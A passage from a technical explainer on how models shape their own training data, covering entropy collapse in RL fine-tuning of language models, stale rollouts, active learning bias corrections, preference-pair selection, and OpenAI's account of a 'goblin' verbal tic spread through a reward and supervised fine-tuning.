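Their remedy, KL-Cov, limits updates on the few tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to the method in an open-source training library, lists an average score of 52.2 on seven mathematics benchmarks for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with KL-Cov, compared with 45.8 with plain GRPO. The gain for a 7-billion-parameter model was only 2 points. Too much randomness is also harmful, and *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that attempts to prevent entropy collapse can instead make entropy explode,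 so that noise overwhelms the learning signal.

Entropy looks less reliable as a gauge in more recent comparisons. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods at two model sizes and finds that their ranking by entropy does not match their ranking by performance. One method drove entropy close to zero early on, yet the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 71.0% of the problems in the standard MATH500 test, compared with 77.2% for the best method.

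In one run from the same comparison, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between updates 3,600 and 4,000 and never recovered. The model's answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every attempt failed, the model had no differences in reward to learn from in most updates, as in the all-zero row of the table above.

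Agents that act over several turns can lose variety in other ways. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues describe an "Echo Trap", in which the models went from varied reasoning to repeating a few fixed phrases. The variation in reward among attempts at the same task often fell before performance did. In one run on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice, this variation dropped sharply at update 40, and the average reward collapsed at update 90. Training on only the 75% of prompts with the most varied rewards delayed the collapse from update 100 to 140, and training on only the top 50% avoided it.

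They also varied the number of attempts per prompt while keeping the total number of attempts fixed. After training on Sokoban, the model solved 21.5% of Frozen Lake tasks if it had made 4 attempts at each prompt, 18.0% if it had made 32, and 12.5% if it had made only one. Each figure comes from 256 test tasks, so a gap of three or four points could be chance, but a gap of nine points probably is not. Making several attempts per prompt lets the algorithm compare outcomes from the same starting point, but it leaves room for fewer prompts, so the model sees fewer situations.

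In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found a kind of narrowing that the usual entropy measure misses. A model's reasoning can vary between attempts and still have little to do with the problem. They trace this to two extra terms in many training recipes, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a bonus for entropy. When all attempts at a prompt earn about the same reward, the reward's part of the update nearly vanishes, but these terms still change the weights in the same way for every prompt. To detect the problem, they check which prompt in the batch makes a given piece of reasoning most probable. With 64 prompts, fully generic reasoning would match its true prompt only 1.6% of the time. A related measure had a correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while the entropy measures had slightly negative correlations. As in the earlier study, training on the prompts with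 the most varied rewards helped.

### Whether training finds new solutions

If training mostly increases the use of solutions the model already favours, it may raise the model's single-attempt score without widening the range of problems it can solve. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For example, if reinforcement learning changes a model's success rate from 2% to 60% on one problem and from 1% to 0% on another, average pass@1 rises from 1.5% to 30%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

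In 2025, Yue and colleagues found this sort of reversal in real models, with base models ahead once k reached the hundreds. Yang compared each of 20 released models with the model its reinforcement learning had started from. All the starting models already wrote out long reasoning. When the starting models often ran out of tokens before answering, 82% of the change in score came from changes in how often the model finished in time. When they had enough tokens, training mostly made the models more consistent on problems they could already solve.

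Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts contributed at most a net 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang subtracted the starting model's gains on problems that only the trained model had failed, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will still fail eight times in a row with probability 66%. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled the answers or read the solutions.

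Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, reach a similar conclusion by replacing reinforcement learning with a method that needs much less computation. It corrects the model only at points where its prediction of the next step is uncertain. Training took tens of problems and minutes on a single graphics processor, and the results matched or exceeded those of full reinforcement learning on six mathematics benchmarks. This suggests that the gains on those benchmarks did not require the model to learn new strategies.

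Longer training may teach a model more. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short run mainly taught a model to format its answers correctly, but another 2,000 updates raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The original model could still produce most of the solutions if sampled repeatedly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews the wider dispute and reports arguments that a model can find really new solutions if given unfamiliar tasks and enough training time.

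The policy gradient allows for this. Suppose a hard problem requires two techniques, and the model uses each of them 1% of the time, independently. It will combine them in one attempt out of 10,000, so a group of 8 attempts will almost never include the combination. But training on easier problems might reward each technique separately until the model uses each half the time, and then it will combine them in one attempt out of four. Whether that counts as a new solution depends partly on how many samples the test draws from the original model, since even 1,024 would have only about a 10% chance of including the combination. Yang's evidence comes from models of at most 32 billion parameters, so it does not settle what longer training of larger models can achieve.

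### Practice on the learner's own mistakes

A learner that trains on its own attempts also encounters the situations that its mistakes create. In the example from Levine and colleagues, an imitator's worst-case number of mistakes grew with the square of the task's length because it was trained only on an expert's behaviour, which did not include those situations.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, reduces this to growth roughly in proportion to the length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross et al., 2011) introduced the method. It begins with ordinary training on an expert's demonstrations. The learner then acts, and the expert records what it should have done in each situation it reached. The algorithm adds these corrections to all the earlier data, retrains the policy and repeats. When a car drifts towards the edge of the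 road, for example, the expert's corrections become training examples of how to steer back.

The theory treats each round of DAgger as a round of online learning, in which the current policy determines the situations and the expert's corrections determine the loss. Retraining on all the data so far amounts to choosing the policy that would have done best in the past rounds. If this keeps regret low, and some available policy can imitate the expert well across the situations from all rounds, at least one of the successive policies must do well in the situations it produces itself. In tests by Ross and colleagues, DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

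DAgger needs an expert who can supply the right action wherever the learner ends up, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a score. But with reinforcement learning, the learner can learn to recover from a mistake only if at least one of its attempts recovers. Some mistakes can't be undone under either method. For example, a Sokoban player who pushes a box into the wrong corner can't get it out, so the only useful lesson is to avoid that push.

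### Why on-policy training forgets less

On-policy training tends to preserve a model's older abilities, as the experiments by Chen and colleagues showed earlier. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain this by how far training moves the model from its starting point. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

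where $\pi_0$ is the policy before training and π is the policy afterwards. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows when training makes formerly common outputs rare.

The earlier model, which used X 60% of the time, Y 15% and the faulty W 25%, could reach 99% accuracy by cutting W to 1% and keeping X and Y in their old proportion of four to one. This gives a KL divergence of 0.60. Supervised training on a dataset in which every answer happens to use Y might instead give Y 98% and X and W 1% each. That policy is just as accurate, but its KL divergence is 2.98. Reinforcement learning tends towards the solution closer to the original model because it reweights answers the model already gives, though it doesn't keep the proportions exactly, as the example of narrowing showed.

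In a small image-recognition task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In language models it accounted for 71%. They also considered whether reinforcement learning's benefit came from learning what not to do, since, unlike supervised training, it lowers the probability of failed attempts. But on-policy training that ignored the failures still moved the model less than supervised training did.

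Supervised training can match or beat this result if the data come from the right distribution. In the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the set of correct labels closest to the original model, and training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning worked about as well as the reinforcement learning itself. Chen and colleagues also found that training on recorded answers from a reinforcement-learning run could prevent much of the forgetting. The feedback loop is therefore one way to find data that stay close to the model, but a later learner can use those data without its own loop.

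### Replay buffers and stale rollouts

Strictly on-policy training discards every rollout after one update. Reusing rollouts saves compute, but the model then learns partly from what earlier versions of it did. If a replay buffer holds the last ten batches, the newest policy has supplied only a tenth of the data. Bad behaviour therefore stays in the data for a while after the policy has stopped producing it, and good new behaviour takes time to become common there.

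In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues compared agents that collected new rollouts before every update with agents that reused each set of rollouts for five or ten updates. The agents with fresh rollouts learned faster and did better on related tasks.

PPO and GRPO correct for the difference between the old policy and the new one with the policy ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

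This is importance weighting again, with ρ as the weight. Very large ratios make the estimate noisy, so PPO maximises a clipped version:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Here ε is a limit such as 0.2, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end. Suppose the old policy took an action 10% of the time and the action had a positive advantage. Updates can raise its probability until it reaches 12%, after which this data point has no further effect. If the advantage was negative, updates can lower the probability only until it reaches 8%. But if an action with a positive advantage has fallen to 7%, the gradient is still nonzero, so updates can raise its probability again.

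The clip limits how much the policy can gain from old data, but it does not fully correct for the data's age. It also affects exploration, because an action with probability 50% can rise to 60% on one batch, while one with probability 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) proves, for random rewards, that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. In experiments with real rewards, adjusting the two limits separately was enough to prevent entropy collapse.

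Data can also be stale without a replay buffer. A reasoning model may write more than 100,000 tokens for one answer, and a system that waits for the slowest answer leaves expensive hardware idle. Many systems therefore keep updating the model while other machines are still generating answers. *DORA* (2026) describes a common safeguard, a limit on how many versions the policy that wrote a rollout may lag behind the policy being trained. Even a system that waits can be slightly off-policy, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model may calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

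Small differences in token probability compound over a long answer. If the current policy gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old policy did, the ratio for the whole answer is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. Systems handle this by using a separate ratio for each token, averaging the ratios across the answer, or capping them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with a cap of 2. Capping introduces a small bias but prevents a few rollouts from dominating the update.

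*AsyncWebRL* (2026) instead splits the ratio in two:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{behave}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behave}}} \times \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

The policy $\pi_{\text{behave}}$ generated the rollout, and $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is the policy at the start of the current update. The left-hand factor corrects for the rollout's age. The clip applies only to the right-hand factor, so the rollout's age does not count towards the clipping limit.

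Advantages can go out of date too. If one of 8 attempts by an old policy succeeded, GRPO gives that success an advantage of +2.65. If the current policy succeeds half the time, a success in a typical new group would get only +1. The policy ratio does not correct for this difference. *COPC* (2026) adds a correction for stale advantages to a version of PPO. Its improvements persisted when rollouts were 64 updates old, and training ran 1.7 times as fast as with a system that waits for each batch.

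Old data can also be worth keeping when they contain rare successes. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, on-policy training uses that success briefly, and the model may not produce another for a long time. Yang describes a method that stores such successes and adds them to later groups of attempts at the same problem. A group that would have had eight failures then contains a success, so its advantages are no longer all zero.

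## Active learning: choosing which examples to have labelled

In active learning, the examples usually exist already and the model only affects which ones people label, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates the attempts it learns from. Active learning is useful when examples are plentiful and labels are expensive. A hospital might have a million scans but only enough money for radiologists to label two thousand.

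The most common version draws on a fixed pool of unlabelled examples:

1. People label a small random sample from the pool.
2. The algorithm trains a model on all the labels so far.
3. An acquisition rule scores every unlabelled example, usually from the model's predictions.
4. People label the examples with the highest scores.
5. The algorithm adds the new labels to the training set and returns to step 2, until the labelling budget runs out.

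The model's influence on its data has a clear limit. If x is an example and y its label, the probability of the next data point is

$$P(x, y \mid \theta_t) = q(x \mid \theta_t)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The current weights θ_t affect q, the probability of picking x, but not p, the probability that a person gives x the label y. A model that mistakes a certain kind of tumour for a cyst may never select an example of one for labelling, but if it does, its mistake has no effect on the radiologist's label. The main danger is therefore missing data, since the model cannot make the labels wrong. This limit holds less strictly in some recent language-model systems.

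### Acquisition rules

Uncertainty sampling picks the examples whose labels the model predicts with the least confidence. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, the same formula used earlier to measure narrowing in reinforcement learning. A scan with a predicted 50% chance of showing a tumour scores 0.69, while one with a 90% chance scores 0.33. The method needs little extra computation because the model already produces these probabilities. It concentrates labels near the boundary between classes, where they are most likely to change the model.

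However, a model can also be uncertain because a scan is too blurred for anyone to read, in which case the label teaches it little. Disagreement rules address this by training several models, called a committee, and picking the examples on which they differ. One version scores an example x by

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{y} P_c(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{P_c(y \mid x)}{\bar P(y \mid x)}$$

where $P_c$ is the prediction of member c, C is the number of members and $\bar P$ is their average prediction. If every member gives the blurred scan a 50% chance of showing a tumour, it scores 0. If half the members give another scan 95% and the other half give it 5%, the average is again 50%, so both scans have the same entropy, but the second scores 0.49 for disagreement. The drawback is the cost of training several models. A cheaper method, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), can run one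 network many times with random parts switched off and compare the results.

Coverage rules spread the labels out, so that every unlabelled example is close to a labelled one. This helps when people label in batches, because the hundred most uncertain scans may be near-copies. Coverage rules also rely less on the model's predictions, so they are less likely to miss regions where it is confidently wrong. But they use some labels on easy regions. *Cleaning the Pool* (2025) combines the approaches, using several rules to filter out uninformative examples and a coverage rule to pick the final batch from the rest. It also warns that a badly chosen rule can do worse than random sampling.

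Active learning can greatly reduce the number of labels needed in simple cases. Suppose each scan has one measurement, and every scan above some unknown threshold shows a tumour. Finding the threshold to within a millionth of the data takes about a million random labels. Dasgupta points out in *Two faces of active learning* that a learner needs only about 20 if it always asks about the middle of the remaining range, because each label halves that range. The reduction is smaller when no available classifier is perfect. If the best one misclassifies a fraction ν of the data, then under the guarantees Dasgupta reviews, active learning eventually reduces the number of labels only by a factor of about 1/ν. With a best possible error of 5%, that is a factor of 20, compared with 50,000 in the scan example.

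### A region the learner never examines

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give an example in which uncertainty sampling settles on the wrong answer and stays there. The data lie along a line in four groups:

| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True label |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | Negative |
| Second | 5% | Positive |
| Third | 5% | Negative in the left half, positive in the right half |
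| Fourth | 45% | Positive |

The classifier has to be a single threshold that classes everything to its right as positive. The best threshold lies between the first two groups and misclassifies only the left half of the third group, for an error of 2.5%.

Suppose the learner starts with ten random labels. There is a 35% chance that all ten come from the two large groups. If they do, the learner puts its threshold about halfway between those groups, which is inside the third group. It then queries the unlabelled point nearest the threshold, which is also in the third group, as is every later query. The learner gradually finds where that group changes from negative to positive. Its final threshold classifies the whole third group correctly but misclassifies the whole second group as negative, so its error is 5%. More labels do not reduce this error, because none of them come from the second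 group.

This learner has stopped collecting the data that would correct it, like the two-option learner that stopped choosing the better option. Uncertainty sampling doesn't prevent this, because it selects examples the model is unsure about, and the model is confident about the second group.

Adding some random queries is not enough. If 10% of queries are random, about one query in 200 lands in the second group and returns a positive label. Over the same 200 queries, the learner also gets about 90 negative labels from the left half of the third group, which holds only 2.5% of the data but supplies about 45% of the labels. Moving the threshold to the left of the second group would classify one more labelled point correctly but misclassify all 90 of these.

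One remedy that Dasgupta describes is to keep every threshold whose error on the labels so far is close to the lowest, and to query any point that two of these thresholds label differently. After the first ten labels, the surviving thresholds include all those between the two large groups. These label the second group differently, so the learner will query points in it. When all surviving thresholds give a point the same label, the learner adds the point to the training set with that label, so the training set keeps the same proportions as the data.

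Dasgupta and Hsu instead sort the pool into nested clusters and query random points within each one. The learner moves its queries away from a cluster only after random draws show that nearly all its labels are the same. This method can still do worse than random sampling. Suppose two clusters are the same size, but one has 5% minority labels and the other has 50%. The learner sends ten times as many queries to the evenly mixed cluster. Random sampling would do better if that cluster can't be divided usefully while the other could be split into two pure parts. Dasgupta and Hsu argue that the damage is limited.

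### Correcting the proportions with weights

Importance weighting offers another way to restore the proportions. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, start from the usual estimate of a model's average loss, or error, over a pool of N points. It is the plain average over the M points that people have labelled:

$$\tilde R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L_m$$

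where $L_m$ is the loss on the m-th point labelled. Active learning favours difficult points, so this average usually overstates the loss over the whole pool. Training on it also minimises the wrong quantity. Their correction, the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), multiplies each loss by a weight:

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

Here $q_m$ is the probability that the rule would pick that point at draw $m$. Ordinary importance weights would not work, because each point leaves the pool once it has a label. If the rule picks uniformly at random, every weight is 1.

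Take a pool of four points and a budget of two labels. For the first draw, the formula becomes

$$v_1 = 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\left(\frac{1}{4q_1} - 1\right)$$

A point the rule picked with probability 0.7 gets a weight of 0.57, and one picked with probability 0.1 gets a weight of 2.0.

Suppose the model has a loss of 0.9 on one hard point and 0.1 on each of three easy ones, so the true average is 0.3. The rule picks the hard point first with probability 0.7 and each easy point with probability 0.1. For the second draw, it rescales the probabilities of the remaining points, and the weight is $1/(3q_2)$.

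| Points labelled, in order | Probability | Plain average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, then easy | 70% | 0.50 | 0.307 |
| Easy, then hard | 23.3% | 0.50 | 0.293 |
| Easy, then easy | 6.7% | 0.10 | 0.250 |
| Average over all outcomes | | 0.473 | 0.300 |

The weighted estimate is right on average, and here it also varies less, because the point with the large loss gets a small weight. If the rule picked points exactly in proportion to their losses, the estimate would be 0.3 every time. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this holds for any pool, although in practice nobody knows the losses in advance.

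Like other importance weighting, the correction works only if every unlabelled point has a non-zero probability of being picked at each draw. A rule that always takes the most uncertain point violates this, so the points it could never pick count as having no loss. In the four-group example, the learner's final threshold makes all its mistakes in the second group, so without queries there its estimated error would be zero.

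Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to meet the requirement. A builder can convert the scores into probabilities, so that higher-scoring points are more likely to be picked, or can pick a random point in a small fraction of draws. The second method can produce extreme weights, which smoother probabilities avoid. Suppose the pool has 10,000 points, the budget is 200 labels, and 10% of draws are random. Halfway through, a point that the acquisition rule picked gets a weight of about 0.01, while a point that only a random draw could have picked gets about 9.9. The weighted training set then depends almost entirely on about 20 random labels, which wastes most of the budget.

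### When the correction helps

In the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the weights improved linear regression, which fits a straight line to the data. A straight line can't fit every region well, so the share of the data in each region determines which regions it fits best. Too many unusual points pull the line away from the ordinary ones.

The weights did not help a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that learned to recognise handwritten digits. They removed the bias without making the loss estimate noisier, but the network did slightly worse on test data. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a flexible model fits its training examples better than new ones. Overfitting makes the training loss too low, while choosing difficult examples makes it too high. The two biases partly cancel, so removing only one can make the model worse.

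*Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) tested this explanation. A depth uncertainty network averages predictions from shallow and deep versions of itself, and can rely more on the simpler, shallow ones when it has little data. It overfitted less than a standard comparison network, which left less overfitting for the active-learning bias to cancel, so correcting the bias should have helped. The weights removed the bias, but performance on test data hardly changed.

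Murray and colleagues suggest that the weights reduce bias but make training noisier, and that for flexible models the two effects offset each other. A straight line can be estimated from few points, so the extra noise matters less. They also dispute the idea that overfitting cancels the bias, because they count overfitting as variance, which adds to a model's error whatever its bias. Their own explanation is still a hypothesis. Their rule for picking points differed from the one in the earlier linear experiment, so the results are not directly comparable.

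The case for weights is stronger when evaluating a finished model, because there is no training and so no overfitting to offset. Careful selection can save labels here too. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses a second model to help choose which test questions to label. With 70 labels, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimated score by up to 28% compared with choosing questions at random.

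### Data chosen for one model and used by another

Labelled data is often still used after the model that selected it has been replaced. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested what happens when a different model is trained on that data. They had three kinds of text classifier each choose training examples from four datasets, then trained every classifier on every resulting set.

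Classifiers did better with examples they had chosen themselves than with random ones in 60.9% of the comparisons, but with examples another classifier had chosen, they did so in only 37.5%. On one task, separating objective from subjective sentences, an LSTM, a type of neural network, reached 87.6% accuracy with its own choices, 86.7% with random examples and 85.8% with examples chosen by another type of network. The examples one model is uncertain about may be of little use to another, which then has an unrepresentative dataset without the intended benefit.

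The results were better for finding names of people and places in text, where examples chosen by the model itself or by another model consistently beat random sampling. Lowell and colleagues could not identify in advance which tasks would benefit. In 75% of the text-classification settings, at least one acquisition rule beat random sampling, but a practitioner has to pick a rule before seeing the results. Checking whether the rule worked requires labelling a random sample for comparison, which offsets some of the labelling saved.

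Recording the selection probabilities may make the data easier to reuse, because they can be used to correct the proportions of examples in the data when training a later model. Hsu and Langford's *The End of the Beginning of Active Learning* describes a method that combines disagreement-based selection with importance weighting, and reports that it works even if the learning algorithm changes.

### Active learning with language models

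A pretrained language model has already learned much of what most tasks require, which can make its uncertainty more informative. *Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation* (2026) trains a model to mark which words one Latin passage has borrowed from another. After initial training on synthetic examples, the model scored 84.58 with 200 annotated pairs of passages chosen by uncertainty, about the same as with all the annotated pairs (84.44), and 83.54 with 200 pairs chosen at random. Without the synthetic training, random selection did better than uncertainty sampling, presumably because the model had not yet learned enough for its uncertainty to be informative.

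In that project, people corrected the model's draft annotations instead of annotating from scratch. This saves work, but it also gives the model some influence over the final annotations, since an annotator may leave a plausible mistake in place. The survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025) describes systems that go further, using language models to select examples, write new ones and supply labels.

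*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) uses a larger teacher model to generate training data for a smaller student, and bases what the teacher generates on the student's current performance. Random selection needed 33% to 100% more data to match the best selection methods. Simple uncertainty sampling did about as well as methods that use more compute by asking a language model to score the examples, while two methods designed to increase variety did little better than random selection.

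Active learning can also reduce the number of correct answers that reinforcement learning needs. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems, using the majority answer among a model's own attempts as the label. Performance rose at first and then collapsed, as training reinforced answers that were common but wrong. They therefore looked for the problems where knowing the correct answer would change the update most. For each problem, they calculated the GRPO advantages of all attempts under the majority label and under the correct label, and measured the distance between the two lists.

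Suppose five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer. The distance is 4.9 if one of the other three is right and 2.8 if none is. The correct label stops training from rewarding the wrong answer in both cases, but it identifies a correct attempt to reinforce only in the first.

Nobody can calculate this distance before obtaining the label, so Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers to make predictions from signals such as the lengths of the attempts and how much their answers agree. One classifier predicts whether the majority answer is right, and the system keeps the majority labels that look reliable for training. The other predicts the distance for the remaining problems. The system requests labels for those with the largest predicted distance and discards the rest. With correct answers for 20% of the problems, this method consistently beat training on majority labels alone and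 closed much of the gap with training on correct answers for all of them.

### Choosing which answers people compare

Developers often train language models on preferences. A person, or another model acting as a judge, sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. These choices can train a reward model, which then scores new answers. Alternatively, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs themselves, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The usual model of preferences, called Bradley–Terry, gives each answer a reward r and sets the probability that someone prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

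$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Researchers disagree about which pairs are worth labelling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for near-ties and proves a bound on how many labels its method needs. The Bradley–Terry formula supports this choice, because the information one comparison gives about the difference in reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a tie but only 0.045 when the rewards differ by 3. If one answer is obviously better, the label adds little to what the reward model already predicted.

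Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that large differences in quality work better for fine-tuning. For each prompt, 30 language models write answers, and a reward model estimates the quality of each answer and its own uncertainty. A selection rule picks two answers, a judge model labels the pair, and the reward model trains on the result before the next batch. They then used the finished datasets to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model, in percentage points:

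| How the rule picks a pair | Policy, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that both look good | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| A probable best and a probable worst answer | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| A large model's answer over a small model's, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Pairs of similarly good answers gave the policy a weak signal. With the best-against-worst rule, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better policy than 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed more, about 40,000 pairs, to match the original full dataset. The savings matter less for DPO, because assuming that the large model is always right (last row) required no labels and worked slightly better, although it produced a poor reward model. The best-against-worst rule also reduces only the labelling, because 30 models still have to answer every prompt.

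Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from active selection when the policy wrote all the candidates itself. Their method picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. It did no better overall than choosing pairs at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. However, it helped one fragile model, Gemma-2B, keep its general abilities. In training for harmlessness with one of the judges, random selection lowered that model's benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points on average, with very large variation between runs, while active selection left it unchanged. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their results may differ from those of ActiveUltraFeedback partly because its candidates came from 30 different models, which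 offer a wider range of quality than one policy does.

### When the policy writes the candidates

A policy that writes the answers people compare has more influence over its data than a classifier that picks examples from a fixed pool. People can say which of two answers is better, but their choice doesn't show whether an answer the policy never wrote would have been better than both.

Suppose the policy answers in style Y 2% of the time and in style X otherwise, and people prefer Y. Two random answers include one of each style only 3.9% of the time, so most labels give no information about which style is better. If the policy writes eight candidates, at least one is in style Y 15% of the time, and a good acquisition rule can then pick a mixed pair. Active selection can therefore make better use of rare answers, but no rule can select style Y if the policy never writes in it. The policy might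 also steer what a reward model learns, which a later section examines.

The set-ups differ in how much they leave to the model:

| Set-up | Who writes the material? | What guides the choice? | Who supplies the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pool-based learning | People or the outside world | The model in training | People |
| ActiveUltraFeedback | 30 other models | A reward model in training | A judge model |
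| The experiments of Oh and colleagues | The current policy | The current policy | A judge model |
| CoAct | The current model, including some of the prompts | The current model | An outside annotator for some pairs, the model for the rest |

Some methods select both a comparison and the person who will judge it, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its main title with the textbook cited earlier. If annotators have different preferences, this gives the learner some influence over the answer as well as the question. The method in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) instead selects which two language models to compare on each prompt, and corrects for preferences that do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula.

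*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), in the last row of the table, gives the model the widest influence over its training data. The current model answers each problem several times. The most common answer becomes the preferred one, and the least common becomes the rejected one. An outside annotator checks the pairs where the model's answers agree least. The annotator also checks some pairs where the answers agree strongly but the problem looks unlike those the model has already got right, since the model may be consistently wrong there. Training uses the model's own labels for the other high-agreement pairs. The model also writes new problems based on ones that the annotator has confirmed it can solve.

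On a test of school mathematics, one model's accuracy rose from 23.5% to 43.6% after four rounds, compared with 34.6% when the annotator labelled random pairs. Xu and colleagues also prove that adding self-labelled pairs reduces the policy's shortfall from the best possible policy by a factor of at least

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{N_{\text{AI}}\,(1 - 2\varepsilon)^2}{N_{\text{o}}}}$$

where $N_{\text{o}}$ is the number of pairs that the annotator labelled, $N_{\text{AI}}$ is the number that the model labelled, and ε is the model's error rate. With 1,000 annotated pairs and 4,000 self-labelled ones, of which 20% are wrong, the factor is about 1.6. But the proof assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction, like random noise. A model that repeatedly makes the same mistake does not meet that assumption, and those are the errors that the extra checks on high-agreement pairs are meant to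 catch.

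## When a model's outputs come back as training data

When people label examples from a fixed pool, a model's mistakes can leave gaps in its data but cannot change the labels. This is no longer true if the model's earlier outputs return to its training data as labels or examples. In 2026 OpenAI traced a case of this in its own products. The behaviour was harmless and easy to count, so the steps are unusually easy to follow.

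### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

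The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and staff found that most of it came from responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

The instructions for Nerdy asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To explain the rest, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement-learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts on the same tasks that did not. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit it gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned creatures.

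OpenAI describes the resulting feedback loop in five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in later rollouts.
4. Developers use some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.
5. The model produces the tic even more readily.

The first three steps are the ordinary loop of on-policy reinforcement learning, which typically uses a rollout for a few updates and then discards it. A later reward can still penalize the tic. The fourth step keeps the output in use for much longer, as supervised fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the whole answer, including the goblin.

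### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI counted the mentions in ChatGPT and directly measured how much the reward favoured creature words. It also tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only when those instructions were present.

OpenAI infers from this parallel rise that the habit spread from Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. That is plausible, because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. But another cause affecting both, such as a second reward that favoured similar habits, would produce the same pattern. A training run without the Nerdy reward could distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI does not report one.

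The evidence for the fourth and fifth steps comes from a search of the supervised data for GPT-5.5, in which OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search shows that the words were in the data, but not how much those examples strengthened the habit.

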